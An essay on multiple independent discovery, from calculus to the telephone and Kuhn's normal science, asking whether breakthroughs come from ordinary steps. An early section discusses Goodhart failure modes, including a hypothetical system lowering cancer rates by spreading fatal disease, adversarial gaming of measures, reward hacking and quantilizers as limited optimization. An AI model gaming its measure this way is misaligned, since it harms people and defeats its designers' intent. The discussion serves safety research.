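# Multiple independent discovery and incremental science as evidence that breakthroughs follow from ordinary steps

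## The claim and the ideas it rests on

On 18 June 1858 Charles Darwin received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Malay islands. It set out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had sketched in 1842 but not published. "I never saw a more striking coincidence," Darwin wrote that day to the geologist Charles Lyell (*To Charles Lyell*, Darwin Correspondence Project). If Darwin and Wallace had both died that summer, would someone else have found natural selection before long?

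Sociologists of science call a discovery or invention a multiple when two or more people or groups make it independently. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or group made, as far as the record shows. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) wrote that histories of science record thousands of multiples. He took them as a sign that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Much research also advances by small additions to earlier work. Together, these two observations make a breakthrough look like one more step that someone was going to take.

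If that is right, it matters for artificial intelligence, because it bears on how hard an AI system has to search before it can do something of great value. The argument has four premises:

1. Once the prerequisites of a discovery exist (the earlier results, tools and questions without which nobody could make it), the next step is reachable by many people. Reachable means that a competent researcher who works on the problem with existing knowledge has a non-negligible chance of finding it.
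2. Multiples show this. If two people took the same step without each other's help, the step did not need a unique mind.
3. The people who take such steps are ordinary researchers doing ordinary work, mostly what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, research that solves problems inside an accepted framework.
4. So a chain of ordinary steps can do transformative work, and an AI system that takes only such steps could do it too.

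Some of these premises can be true while others are false. If a step was open to a dozen people alive at the time, but all of them were exceptional, the first two premises hold and the third fails. The fourth assumes the most, because it extends a claim about the history of human science to machines. It also assumes that the steps add up, though a million unremarkable contributions would not necessarily produce a cure for any disease.

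### Why it matters how hard a system searches

Anyone who builds an AI system to pursue a goal has to give it some measure of success, and the measure will leave things out. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimize hard for it. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, gives an example in which the goal is to cure cancer and the measure is the cancer rate. Moderate efforts to lower the rate, such as vaccinating people and reducing smoking, also help people. But a system that pushed the rate as low as possible might find that spreading another fatal illness lowers it further, because people who die of that illness first do not get cancer.

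*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, lists four ways selection can break a measure, roughly in the order they appear as selection gets stronger. In the regressional form, the winner owes some of its score to luck or error, so its true value is lower than its score. In the causal form, somebody raises the measure but the goal doesn't change, because the two were only correlated. In the extremal form, the search reaches cases so unlike the familiar ones that the old correlation no longer holds, which is roughly what happens with the cancer rate. In the adversarial form, an agent with its own aims works out what the measure is and games it.

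That order is a reason to hope for a middle setting, with enough selection to be useful but too little to cause the worst failures. Whether one exists depends on how much selection useful work takes, and we need a unit to measure that.

### Bits of selection and the far tail

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes. One ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome obtained, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay on the same question, gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is one in four, so the result is 2 bits.

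When some outcomes are likelier than others, the fraction becomes a probability. Let *p* be the chance that a single random draw is at least as good as the outcome in question. Then

bits of selection = log₂(1/*p*),

and on average it takes 1/*p* draws to get one that good. One draw in 1,000 is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One in a million is about 20, and every further bit doubles the number of draws.

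The figure is meaningful only relative to the base distribution from which the draws are made. A base distribution is the range of actions that a reference group, such as human researchers, would take, together with their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries (40 bits) to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. But if the draws come from the plays that professional playwrights in London were writing around 1600, and one in a thousand of those is as good, the figure falls to about 10 bits. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out that a solution that is obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find.

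The far tail is the region of outcomes so rare under the base distribution that only very strong selection finds them. The first premise is that earlier work can move a result out of this region. A result in the far tail for mathematicians in 1500 may have been only a few bits out for those in 1670, because the work done in between changed what mathematicians were likely to try.

Simple arithmetic shows how a chain of ordinary steps could lead to a breakthrough. Suppose a breakthrough consists of ten steps, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning up in a random draw. Someone who had to get all ten right at once would need about 2¹⁰⁰ draws, a 31-digit number. Someone who can recognise each good step and keep it before looking for the next needs about 1,000 draws per step, or 10,000 in total. The breakthrough is about 100 bits from the start, but each step covers only about 10. The second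 search is shorter only because each good step can be recognised when it turns up. If the first nine look worthless until somebody has taken the tenth, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰ draws again.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the idea of limited selection into a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent, which is a little over 3 bits of selection, and a 0.001-quantilizer applies about 10 bits. A maximizer instead takes the action with the highest expected score, however strange.

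The base distribution might consist of things a person could do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them. Almost no medical researcher would try to lower the cancer rate by spreading another disease, so that plan starts with very little probability. It may well rank at the very top, but the top fraction also contains many ordinary good plans, and the random pick will probably land on one of those. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even for someone who can't vouch for any particular apple. Taylor also proved a limit on the expected harm relative to the base distribution.

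MIRI acknowledged that a system unlikely to come up with extraordinary strategies loses some of the benefits of a very capable AI along with some of the risks. A quantilizer over researchers' actions gives up little if breakthroughs come from things researchers were fairly likely to do anyway, but nearly everything people wanted it for if breakthroughs come from very unlikely actions. The history of discovery is evidence about which is true, and so about AI design.

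### The case for the far tail

The opposing view, which has a reasonable argument behind it, is that world-changing work may lie so far from what researchers ordinarily do that any system able to find it is dangerous. People have already tried for most of the achievements they most want from advanced AI. Decades of work by a great many able researchers have not produced a general cure for cancer, so a cure must be rare among the things such researchers do, and it could as easily be 60 bits out as 10. A search that reaches 60 bits gets there through plans that no human would have considered. Among the plans that score well on a flawed measure, the harmful ones may outnumber the good ones. Any system able to find the cure would then also be able to find the harmful plans, because both require the same ability.

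This argument relies heavily on inferring that a result is rare because nobody has managed it, and that inference is weaker than it looks. A result can be out of reach this year because a prerequisite is missing, then take little searching to find once the prerequisite arrives. Natural selection did not occur to the evolutionist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck at the start of the nineteenth century, but by 1858 two people had thought of it. Long failure is evidence that a result is rare only if the prerequisites were there all along, which is hard to tell while people are still searching. On the other hand, people who hope to reach a cure through a chain of ordinary steps can't identify that chain either, and are betting that it exists.

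Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection. It describes the intuition behind limited optimization, that reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend) takes more optimization pressure to discover than the behaviour the designers wanted. The researchers still do not expect the method to be worthwhile, because it limits the system's planning and execution on all tasks, including harmless ones. History can't settle whether they are right, since the loss in performance depends on the system and the task, but it provides some evidence about how large that loss has to be for research.

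### Where the thesis came from

The first two premises are much older than worries about AI. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) reached them in *The Superorganic* while arguing against eugenics and racial theories of history. He accepted that people inherit different abilities but denied that this explains why civilizations change, and he used inventions as his evidence. He had no doubt that if Darwin and Wallace had both died early, others close behind them would have done the work almost at once.

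Kroeber's main example was heredity. Gregor Mendel published his laws in 1865 and biologists took no notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at them independently within a few weeks. Kroeber wrote that without these three, it was "certain" that others would have announced the same principles within a year. He also cited the discovery of oxygen (Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele), the prediction of Neptune (John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier) and even the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in the same summer.

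Kroeber is more certain here than his evidence warrants. He names nobody who was about to find Mendel's laws in 1901. He also maintains that they could have been discovered only in 1900, although Mendel had published them thirty-five years earlier. That makes sense only if a discovery is dated from when other scientists are ready to use it, which is a claim about reception. Mendel is an awkward case for the question of what a single researcher can discover, because apparently nobody else was close to finding the laws when he did.

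Kroeber did not hold the third premise either. He wrote that inventors were all "unusually able men", but he argued that any large population produces such people at a steady rate, so no particular one of them is necessary. He also gave great weight to prerequisites. He thought a hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers would have added less to science than "a dozen plodding mediocrities in the twentieth century".

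In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) collected 148 cases of independent discovery from histories of the sciences and of practical invention. They concluded that inventions do not depend on any one inventor and are inevitable if the preconditions are in place. The cases range from the calculus to the doubly flanged rail, and the telescope alone has nine claimants. Some cases are doubtful, and Ogburn and Thomas marked them as such.

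Merton then reversed the burden of proof, writing in 1961 that singletons are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation". His bolder hypothesis was that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes both statements. One of his examples was the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death and were made again by other people. Merton also cited scientists' concern for priority, which, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, suggests that singletons are only forestalled multiples. Scientists hurry because they believe that someone else is about to make the same discovery.

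This has some merit, because once a result is public, nobody has reason to find it a second time. When several researchers are close to the same result, the record will therefore often name only one of them. But the same reasoning makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any singleton can be explained as a multiple that publication cut short.

Merton's account left room for genius. He held that one scientist of genius is equivalent to many lesser ones, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. By his 1963 paper, he had also found that the thesis was itself a multiple discovery, made by many people including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

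The same paper includes a warning that enthusiasts for the thesis tend to overlook. Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified because the record usually lists only the people who succeeded, not those who worked on the same problem and failed. A list of multiples would therefore show the same entry whether two researchers succeeded out of three who tried or out of three thousand. If each researcher's effort counts as one draw, the chance of success per draw is 2 in 3 in the first case, or less than 1 bit of improbability, and 1 in 1,500 in the second, or more than 10 bits.

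## What the discoverers of calculus, natural selection, energy conservation and the telephone had to work from

A list of multiples also omits what each discoverer already had, whether one knew of the other's work, and how closely their results matched. These details determine how strong each case is as evidence. If the second discoverer had a hint from the first, the pair is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries. If the two found different things, each may be a singleton. Calculus, natural selection, the conservation of energy and the telephone come up in most discussions of the subject, and historians have studied all four closely enough for us to check these details.

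### Calculus

Calculus solves two old problems, finding the tangent to a curve (the straight line that touches it at a point and has the same slope there) and finding the area under a curve. By 1660 mathematicians could do both for many curves. In 1635 Bonaventura Cavalieri treated figures as stacks of lines and compared them line by line. He later found the area under *y* = *xⁿ* for whole powers up to the ninth. Pierre de Fermat and John Wallis extended the result to fractional powers, Wallis largely by spotting numerical patterns and assuming they would continue.

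Fermat's method for tangents, from the 1630s, comes surprisingly close to what students learn now. Take the curve *y* = *x*² at *x* = 3, where its height is 9. The tangent there crosses the horizontal axis at some distance *t* to the left of *x* = 3, so its slope is 9/*t*. Now move a small distance *e* to the right. By similar triangles the tangent has risen to 9 + 9*e*/*t*, while the curve has risen to (3 + *e*)², which is 9 + 6*e* + *e*². Fermat treated the two heights as nearly equal:

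9 + 9*e*/*t* ≈ 9 + 6*e* + *e*²

Subtracting 9 and dividing by *e* leaves 9/*t* ≈ 6 + *e*. Fermat then dropped the last *e*, which gives a slope of 6. A student today would write the derivative, 2*x*, and get the same answer.

Fermat could not properly justify dividing by *e*, which requires *e* not to be zero, and then discarding it as if it were zero. Newton and Leibniz had trouble with this too. Mathematicians also had to set up Fermat's calculation afresh for each curve, and roots made it messy. In the 1650s Johann Hudde and René-François de Sluse found mechanical rules that worked for any curve with a polynomial equation. James Gregory in 1668 and Isaac Barrow in 1670 published geometrical proofs that the tangent problem and the area problem are inverses of each other, which means that a mathematician can find areas by running a tangent rule backwards. For example, the curve *y* = *x*³/3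 has slope *x*² at every point, so the area under *y* = *x*² from 0 to 3 is 3³/3, or 9.

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz still had to find general methods. Newton, working mostly in 1665 and 1666, started from Wallis's patterns and found how to write roots and fractions as infinite series of simple powers. He could then apply the tangent rule, or its reverse, to each term, which gave him one procedure for almost any curve then known. He pictured curves as the paths of moving points and called their speeds fluxions. Leibniz, in Paris in 1675, started from the study of sums and differences of number sequences. He wrote *d* for a small difference and ∫ for a sum, and worked out rules for products, quotients and roots that a person could follow without thinking about the geometry. He published in 1684, twenty years before Newton printed a full account of his own method.

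Newton and Leibniz had some contact. Leibniz owned Barrow's book and visited London in 1673 and 1676. On the second visit he read an unpublished tract by Newton and copied out passages about series. Newton also sent him two letters in 1676, with the central idea hidden in an anagram. In 1712 a Royal Society committee found in Newton's favour, in a report that Newton had largely written himself. Historians now accept that Leibniz found his calculus independently, because his manuscripts from October and November 1675, written before he received the letters or saw the tract, already contain his integral and differential symbols.

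Calculus is a good example of multiple independent discovery, because Newton's and Leibniz's versions solve the same problems and each can be translated into the other. James Gregory, who died in 1675 at thirty-six, was also close. He knew that finding tangents and finding areas are inverse problems, and he had many of the series. But all three had read mostly the same few books, which only a few dozen people in Europe could have understood.

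### Natural selection

Darwin and Wallace worked from much of the same material. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply, so that many must die. Darwin read Malthus in September 1838 and saw that individuals with helpful variations would tend to survive. Wallace had read the same book in the 1840s, and he reached the same conclusion when he remembered it during a fever in the Moluccas in February 1858. Both men had spent years collecting animals in the tropics, where neighbouring islands or opposite banks of a river often have similar but distinct species. They had learned from Charles Lyell's geology that the Earth was old enough for slow change to add up. Both also knew *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous bestseller of 1844 that argued for evolution but offered no workable mechanism.

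John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, adds that Darwin and Wallace grew up on an island full of industrial competition. He points out that simultaneous discovery fits two quite different theories of science. One is that the accumulated facts made the conclusion irresistible. The other is that a particular kind of society prompts people to see nature in a particular way. The difference matters for the argument about reachability because, if Victorian Britain supplied the idea of competition, Darwin and Wallace both came from a small and unusual group, and their agreement is weaker evidence of what naturalists elsewhere would have found.

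Breeding is also usually listed as a shared input, but Darwin and Wallace used it in opposite ways. Darwin made it his main analogy. A pigeon fancier chooses which birds will breed, and the struggle to survive has a similar effect in the wild. Wallace rejected the comparison. Opponents of evolution often pointed out that domestic varieties revert to the ancestral form when people stop looking after them. Wallace replied in his 1858 essay that domestic animals live under such abnormal conditions that we can learn nothing about wild ones from them. He also wrote mostly about varieties displacing their parent species, while Darwin wrote about individuals, though historians disagree about how much this difference matters.

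Wallace could not have taken the theory from Darwin's manuscripts of 1842 and 1844, because Darwin had shown them to almost nobody. He did know from a letter of 1857 that Darwin had been working on the question of species for twenty years, which is partly why he sent Darwin his essay. Brooke mentions John Langdon Brooks's claim that Wallace reached the theory first. The manuscripts are strong evidence against this, as is Darwin's letter of September 1857 to the botanist Asa Gray, which summarises the theory and explains how one species splits into several.

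In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner who grew fruit trees, published *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, a book about growing wood for warships. In it he wrote of a "natural process of selection" among plants. In an appendix he argued that the best-adapted individuals survive and pass on their qualities, and suggested that new species could arise this way. Matthew claimed priority in a gardening magazine in 1860, and Darwin conceded in the same magazine that Matthew had anticipated him by many years. Darwin added that nobody could be surprised that naturalists had missed the idea in a book on naval timber.

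Matthew, a fruit grower, had the bare idea before Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, which supports the claim that it didn't take a unique mind. But he did little with it, and it changed nobody's research. Whether natural selection was a multiple discovery depends on what counts as the discovery. At least three people had the idea, but by 1859 only Darwin had also gathered enough evidence to convince naturalists, which took him another twenty years and a book of nearly 500 pages.

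### The conservation of energy

Thomas Kuhn's 1959 paper on energy conservation is probably the most detailed attempt to explain a single multiple discovery. The principle is that energy can change form, for example from motion to heat, but the total stays the same. Kuhn counted twelve people who had reached it, or an essential part of it. *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014) describes how Kuhn grouped them.

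| Who | When | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding, Hermann von Helmholtz | 1842–1847 | A general principle, with numbers |
| Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann, Gustave Hirn | Before 1832 to 1854 | Heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate |
| Karl Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday, Justus von Liebig | 1837–1844 | A single "force" that changes form and cannot be destroyed, without numbers |

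Mayer and Joule reached energy conservation by very different routes. According to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a radio series on the history of technology, Mayer was a ship's doctor who noticed in the tropics in 1840 that sailors' blood was redder than in Germany, and concluded that their bodies were burning less oxygen. Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, wanted to know how much zinc an electric motor consumed for the work it did. This led to an experiment, described in *The Conservation of Energy* (Bowler and Morus, 2020), in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water and the water warmed up. Joule reported in 1845 that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as 890 pounds falling one foot could do. The modern figure is about 778 pounds.

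Kuhn thought three things had prepared scientists to discover energy conservation. Experimenters had learned many ways to turn one natural power into another, such as electricity into magnetism or chemical action into electricity. Engineers were preoccupied with how much work an engine could deliver. And some thinkers, especially in Germany, believed in *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy that saw all the powers of nature as one.

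Katzir (2019) reports in *Employment Before Formulation* that later historians kept only one of these factors, the concern with engines. Physicists had known many conversion processes since the late eighteenth century, so those can't explain why the principle of energy conservation appeared in the 1840s. Closer study found no real connection between any important contributor and *Naturphilosophie*. Bowler and Morus still give conversion processes some weight, but treat them and engines as two aspects of one interest in getting work out of nature economically.

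Katzir's own research adds a prerequisite that Kuhn underrated, the earlier use of arguments from conservation and the impossibility of perpetual motion. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians had proved that living force (mass times speed squared), when combined with a term for position, is conserved in certain frictionless mechanical systems. Most natural philosophers also agreed that perpetual-motion machines were impossible. From the late 1810s, researchers such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère used arguments of this kind to get new results about light and electric currents, a generation before anyone stated the law of energy conservation and without any clear concept of energy. Some of Kuhn's pioneers, including Faraday and Liebig, knew of such earlier uses.

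Historians disagree most deeply about whether the twelve discovered the same thing. Yehuda Elkana argued in 1970 that they had worked on different problems and reached different answers. In Elkana's account, a group in England studied how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another and showed that heat is a kind of motion, while a mostly German group worked on animal heat and on philosophical questions about what nature conserves. Kenneth Caneva went further, concluding that Colding, one of Kuhn's four leading names, had no concept of energy or its conservation. Ricardo Lopes Coelho reread the texts of Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz and found that they had established equivalences, such as between motion and heat, but had not discovered anything indestructible that changes form.

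Elkana's objection is strong against the general principle but weaker against the numbers. Carnot's private notes, which became public only in 1878, give 370 kilogram-metres of work for each kilocalorie of heat. Mayer's figure of 1842 was about 365. Joule's 1845 result was about 488 in the same units, and the modern value is 427. People who got such similar numbers for the rate of exchange between heat and work were presumably measuring the same thing, whatever each of them thought it meant. This was also the result that impressed their contemporaries. Kipnis examined about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first announcements, and found that the mechanical equivalent of heat was by far the most popular concept, while "energy" was rare. In his sample of 25 papers from 1845 to 1850, fourteen cite Joule, eleven cite Carnot, one cites Helmholtz and none cites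 Colding.

Kuhn wrote that Mayer, Joule and Colding had worked "in complete ignorance of the others". But eight of the 25 papers Kipnis counted cite Mayer, which is evidence against the old story that he was ignored. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands the list to twenty pioneers and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were apparently much better known than historians had thought. The paper also traces both Mayer's and Helmholtz's interest in the question to Liebig's confused attack on the idea of a vital force that does work in living bodies. None of this shows that Joule copied Mayer, but it does mean that the twenty can't be counted as twenty independent discoverers, so the longer list is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

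### The telephone

On 14 February 1876 a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for what became the telephone. On the same day a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a notice that Gray was working on an invention and wanted to be told of any competing claim.

The coincidence between Bell and Gray is less odd given that both had been working on the same problem. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages down one wire at once, and an inventor who found a way could expect to become rich. Both men were trying to give each message its own musical tone, and a wire that carries several tones at once is close to one that carries a voice.

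Other parts of the telephone existed as well. In the early 1860s, Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher, had built a device called the *Telephon*, in which a membrane vibrated with the sound and opened and closed an electrical circuit. An on-off current transmits pitch well enough but loses most of what distinguishes one vowel from another, so the device could transmit speech only when very carefully adjusted. Bell also knew of an apparatus by Helmholtz that made artificial vowel sounds. Mark Lemley recounts in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that Bell later testified it had "incited me to experiment of a similar character".

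Reis's device lacked a current that rises and falls continuously with the pressure of the air. Bell's patent and Gray's caveat both cover such a current, but their main designs differed. In Bell's, the voice moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet, which generated the varying current. In Gray's, the voice moved a wire up and down in a liquid, which changed the electrical resistance and therefore the current. Neither man had transmitted an intelligible sentence when the papers were filed. Bell received his patent on 7 March and transmitted his first intelligible sentence three days later, using a liquid transmitter much like Gray's.

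Bell's patent application contained a passage about varying the electrical resistance with a wire in mercury or another liquid, and his critics believe that he or his lawyers added it after learning what was in Elisha Gray's caveat. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell the caveat, but he had earlier sworn the opposite, and Bell denied it. Bell's defenders answer that he used the liquid device only as an experiment, after he had the patent, and then went back to electromagnetic telephones for his public demonstrations and his business. In 1888 the US Supreme Court upheld the patent against several rival companies by four votes to three. The dissenters thought that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had invented the telephone before either Bell or Gray.

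If Bell copied the liquid transmitter from Gray, as he was accused of doing, that part was Gray's invention alone. But Bell had been working on a continuously varying current since 1874, so he did not need Gray for that idea, and there is no good reason to think Gray got it from Bell. The telephone would therefore still be a multiple discovery if "telephone" means a device that sends speech by a varying current, but not if it means a device that someone had made to work, because Gray had only described his.

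### Lemley and his critics

Lemley, a professor of patent law at Stanford, included the telephone among 33 cases he described. He concluded that most important inventions, including the famous ones, are made by several people at about the same time, each improving on what came before. He quoted the Supreme Court's finding that Samuel Morse and three others invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could have learned from the others. He also found that Eli Whitney had competitors building cotton gins with teeth, and that up to eight people have some claim to the steamboat. He argued that if patents exist to reward inventions that nobody else would have made, the patent office should grant very few.

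John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked four of the 33 cases and reported serious errors in all four. Lemley had written that William Sawyer and Albon Man, not Thomas Edison, invented the incandescent light bulb, citing an 1895 Supreme Court decision. According to a summary of the critique on the patent website IPWatchdog, that decision upheld a ruling that Sawyer and Man's patent was invalid, and their lamps burned for only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to one that lasted a hundred times longer. In a further reply on IPWatchdog (2011), Howells and Katznelson wrote that a sentence Lemley attributed to a book about James Watt does not appear in it. They also wrote that Lemley continued to imply that Alexander Fleming had patent rights over penicillin after they had told him that Fleming never patented it.

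Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that challenges to four cases out of 33 left most of his argument intact, and that his critics had not disputed his accounts of the telegraph, the telephone or the computer. He said they had ignored Joseph Swan, who developed a competing light bulb in England. He also claimed that they agreed with him about the steam engine and the car, but they denied agreeing.

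The critics are convincing about the errors, and four bad cases out of four is a poor result for any survey. They are less convincing when they claim that simultaneous invention is very rare. Their evidence is the small number of interferences, the proceedings in which the US patent office decided which of two applicants had invented the same thing first. An interference requires two people to claim the same invention in precise legal terms at nearly the same time. Someone who learns that a rival has already patented the idea will often drop it or change the design, so no interference takes place. Lemley's standard is too broad, because he counts people who "were experimenting along similar lines", which would make almost any invention a multiple. Both sides can be right about the light bulb, because they are answering different questions. Several people made a filament glow inside a glass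 bulb, but whether anyone besides Edison made a lamp worth buying depends mostly on how good Swan's was.

### How the count depends on the definitions

Francis Galton wrote in *English Men of Science* (1874) that the idea of energy conservation "has unnumbered roots". That is easy to accept for all four cases, since the books, instruments and commercial problems behind each are well documented, and the discoverers in each case drew on many of the same ones. It is much harder to say how many independent discoveries resulted, because the answer depends on what one counts as independent and what one counts as the same discovery.

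Stephenson and Macomber (2026), in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, surveyed the mathematics of systems close to a sudden change, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetism or a busy road about to jam. Near such a point, a small disturbance spreads further and takes longer to die out. Physicists measure this with a quantity called the correlation length. Cardiologists, financial analysts, neuroscientists and engineers have their own measures that serve a similar purpose, and they mostly do not cite one another. Stephenson and Macomber count between six and twelve fields that made the discovery independently, depending on how strictly one defines independence.

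The twelve include finance, where an analyst adapted an existing technique, and linguistics, where George Zipf found a regularity in word frequencies long before anyone connected it with critical points. Even six is a generous count, and a strict reader could reduce it to one. Stephenson and Macomber label five of the six "qualified" independent because the researchers had some exposure to the relevant physics. The cardiologists' method, for example, came from a group led by a statistical physicist. The sixth is the study of blackouts in power grids, which they say developed without citing the physics of self-organized criticality. But Ian Dobson, one of the engineers they name, co-authored a 2004 paper on blackouts with "self-organized criticality" in its title. Their table also lists climate science as independent without qualification, but they leave it out of the six.

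Here too, "the same" covers different degrees of similarity. The cardiologists' measure and the financial analysts' are provably equal for one class of random processes. The other measures are alike only in that they identify the same states of a system as critical. That similarity is real, but much looser than the one between Newton's calculus and Leibniz's, whose notations eventually merged into a common language.

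How broadly a discovery is defined affects any estimate of how hard it was to make. With a looser definition, more people count as having made the discovery, and each instance looks more probable. By 1854 at least eight people could claim to have found that heat and work are interchangeable, so that discovery looks like a short step. If the discovery is instead defined as Helmholtz's demonstration in 1847 that conservation follows from either of two general assumptions about nature, only Helmholtz made it.

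## How earlier steps bring a discovery within reach

Several eighteenth-century experimenters measured the attraction between electric charges with ordinary pan balances, and their results followed no simple pattern. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found that the force falls with the square of the distance. Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), attributes the difference to theory. By Coulomb's time electricians thought of electricity as a fluid in which every particle acts on every other at a distance. They therefore knew to measure the force between two small charged bodies, and Coulomb built an instrument to do so. The result surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

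Coulomb's law is the sort of discovery the first premise describes. Earlier work had supplied the question, much of the method and a fair idea of the answer. The remaining work was hard but manageable for someone good with instruments. Kuhn thought most research is like this.

### What a framework supplies

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared framework of a field, and more narrowly for a piece of work that others imitate, such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging a solution. Before a field has one, rival schools spend much of their effort disputing the fundamentals, and each author has to start from first principles. Afterwards, much of that argument ends, and researchers can build on what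 the textbooks already cover.

Kuhn also attributed the speed of normal science partly to the problems researchers choose. He said they mostly pick problems that "only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving". He said that problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace are often not puzzles at all, because they may have no solution.

Researchers succeed at normal science partly because they choose problems they expect to solve, so their success rate is weak evidence that they can solve a problem chosen for its value, such as curing cancer. But scientists can sometimes turn part of such a problem into solvable puzzles. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually short chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it had swapped material with another chromosome. In the 1980s biologists found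 that the swap joins two genes into one that makes an overactive enzyme, and in the 1990s chemists and doctors developed a drug that blocks the enzyme. US regulators approved it in 2001. Nobody could have looked for that drug in 1960, because nobody knew about the enzyme. The drug also works against a few other cancers, but many more have not responded to the same approach.

Confidence that a solution exists also keeps people working when they are making no progress. For much of the eighteenth century, mathematicians tried to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws and failed. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, but most kept it, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it correctly.

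### Anomalies

Kuhn thought normal science was very good at producing surprises, even though it does not aim at them. Researchers build sensitive equipment to check what they expect, and someone who knows exactly what to expect is well placed to notice when something else happens. Noticing can still take time. Kuhn describes a psychology experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. At first nearly everyone took the odd cards for normal ones. Even when people saw the cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognize normal ones, more than a tenth of the odd cards were still not identified correctly.

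Scientists usually ignore an anomaly or explain it away. But if enough serious anomalies pile up, or one casts doubt on equipment that everybody uses, the field loses confidence in its framework. Kuhn called this a crisis. Researchers in different laboratories share a framework and use similar equipment, so they tend to run into the same trouble at about the same time. Kuhn, who had studied energy conservation as a case of simultaneous discovery, saw the frequency of such cases as a sign of how thoroughly normal science prepares the way for change.

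In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) tested Kuhn's distinction between discoveries that theory predicts and those that someone observes first and understands later. He found that the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024 fit it. The Higgs boson is a clear case of prediction, since physicists had expected it for almost fifty years before they detected it in 2012. Physicists found the positron both ways. Carl Anderson observed it in 1932 without much help from theory, while Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found evidence for it at about the same time by using Paul Dirac's equation, which predicts antimatter. Anderson published first, but the positron was easier for Blackett and Occhialini to recognize because they knew what sort of track to look for, while Anderson had to decide that a strange track was not a mistake.

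### Are revolutions more of the same?

Up to this point, Kuhn's account supports the first premise. But he held that in a revolution, scientists replace all or part of their framework with an incompatible one, rather than doing normal science at a faster pace. In his view, no agreed rule determines when to do this or which replacement to choose.

His main example is astronomy. Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move on combinations of circles around the Earth, never quite matched the observations. For centuries astronomers adjusted the circles to remove one discrepancy at a time, but a correction in one place tended to produce an error in another. Each adjustment was reasonable and improved something, but together they never led to a Sun-centred system. When Copernicus published one in 1543, it predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's had, so an astronomer who judged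 each step by accuracy alone would have had no reason to adopt it. The large gain in accuracy came only after Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609.

Revolutions can also lose explanations. Philosophers call this Kuhn-loss. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, said that metals resemble one another because they all contain it. Lavoisier's chemistry offered no replacement for this explanation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn required a new framework to keep almost all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems. He thought that revolutions make progress overall.

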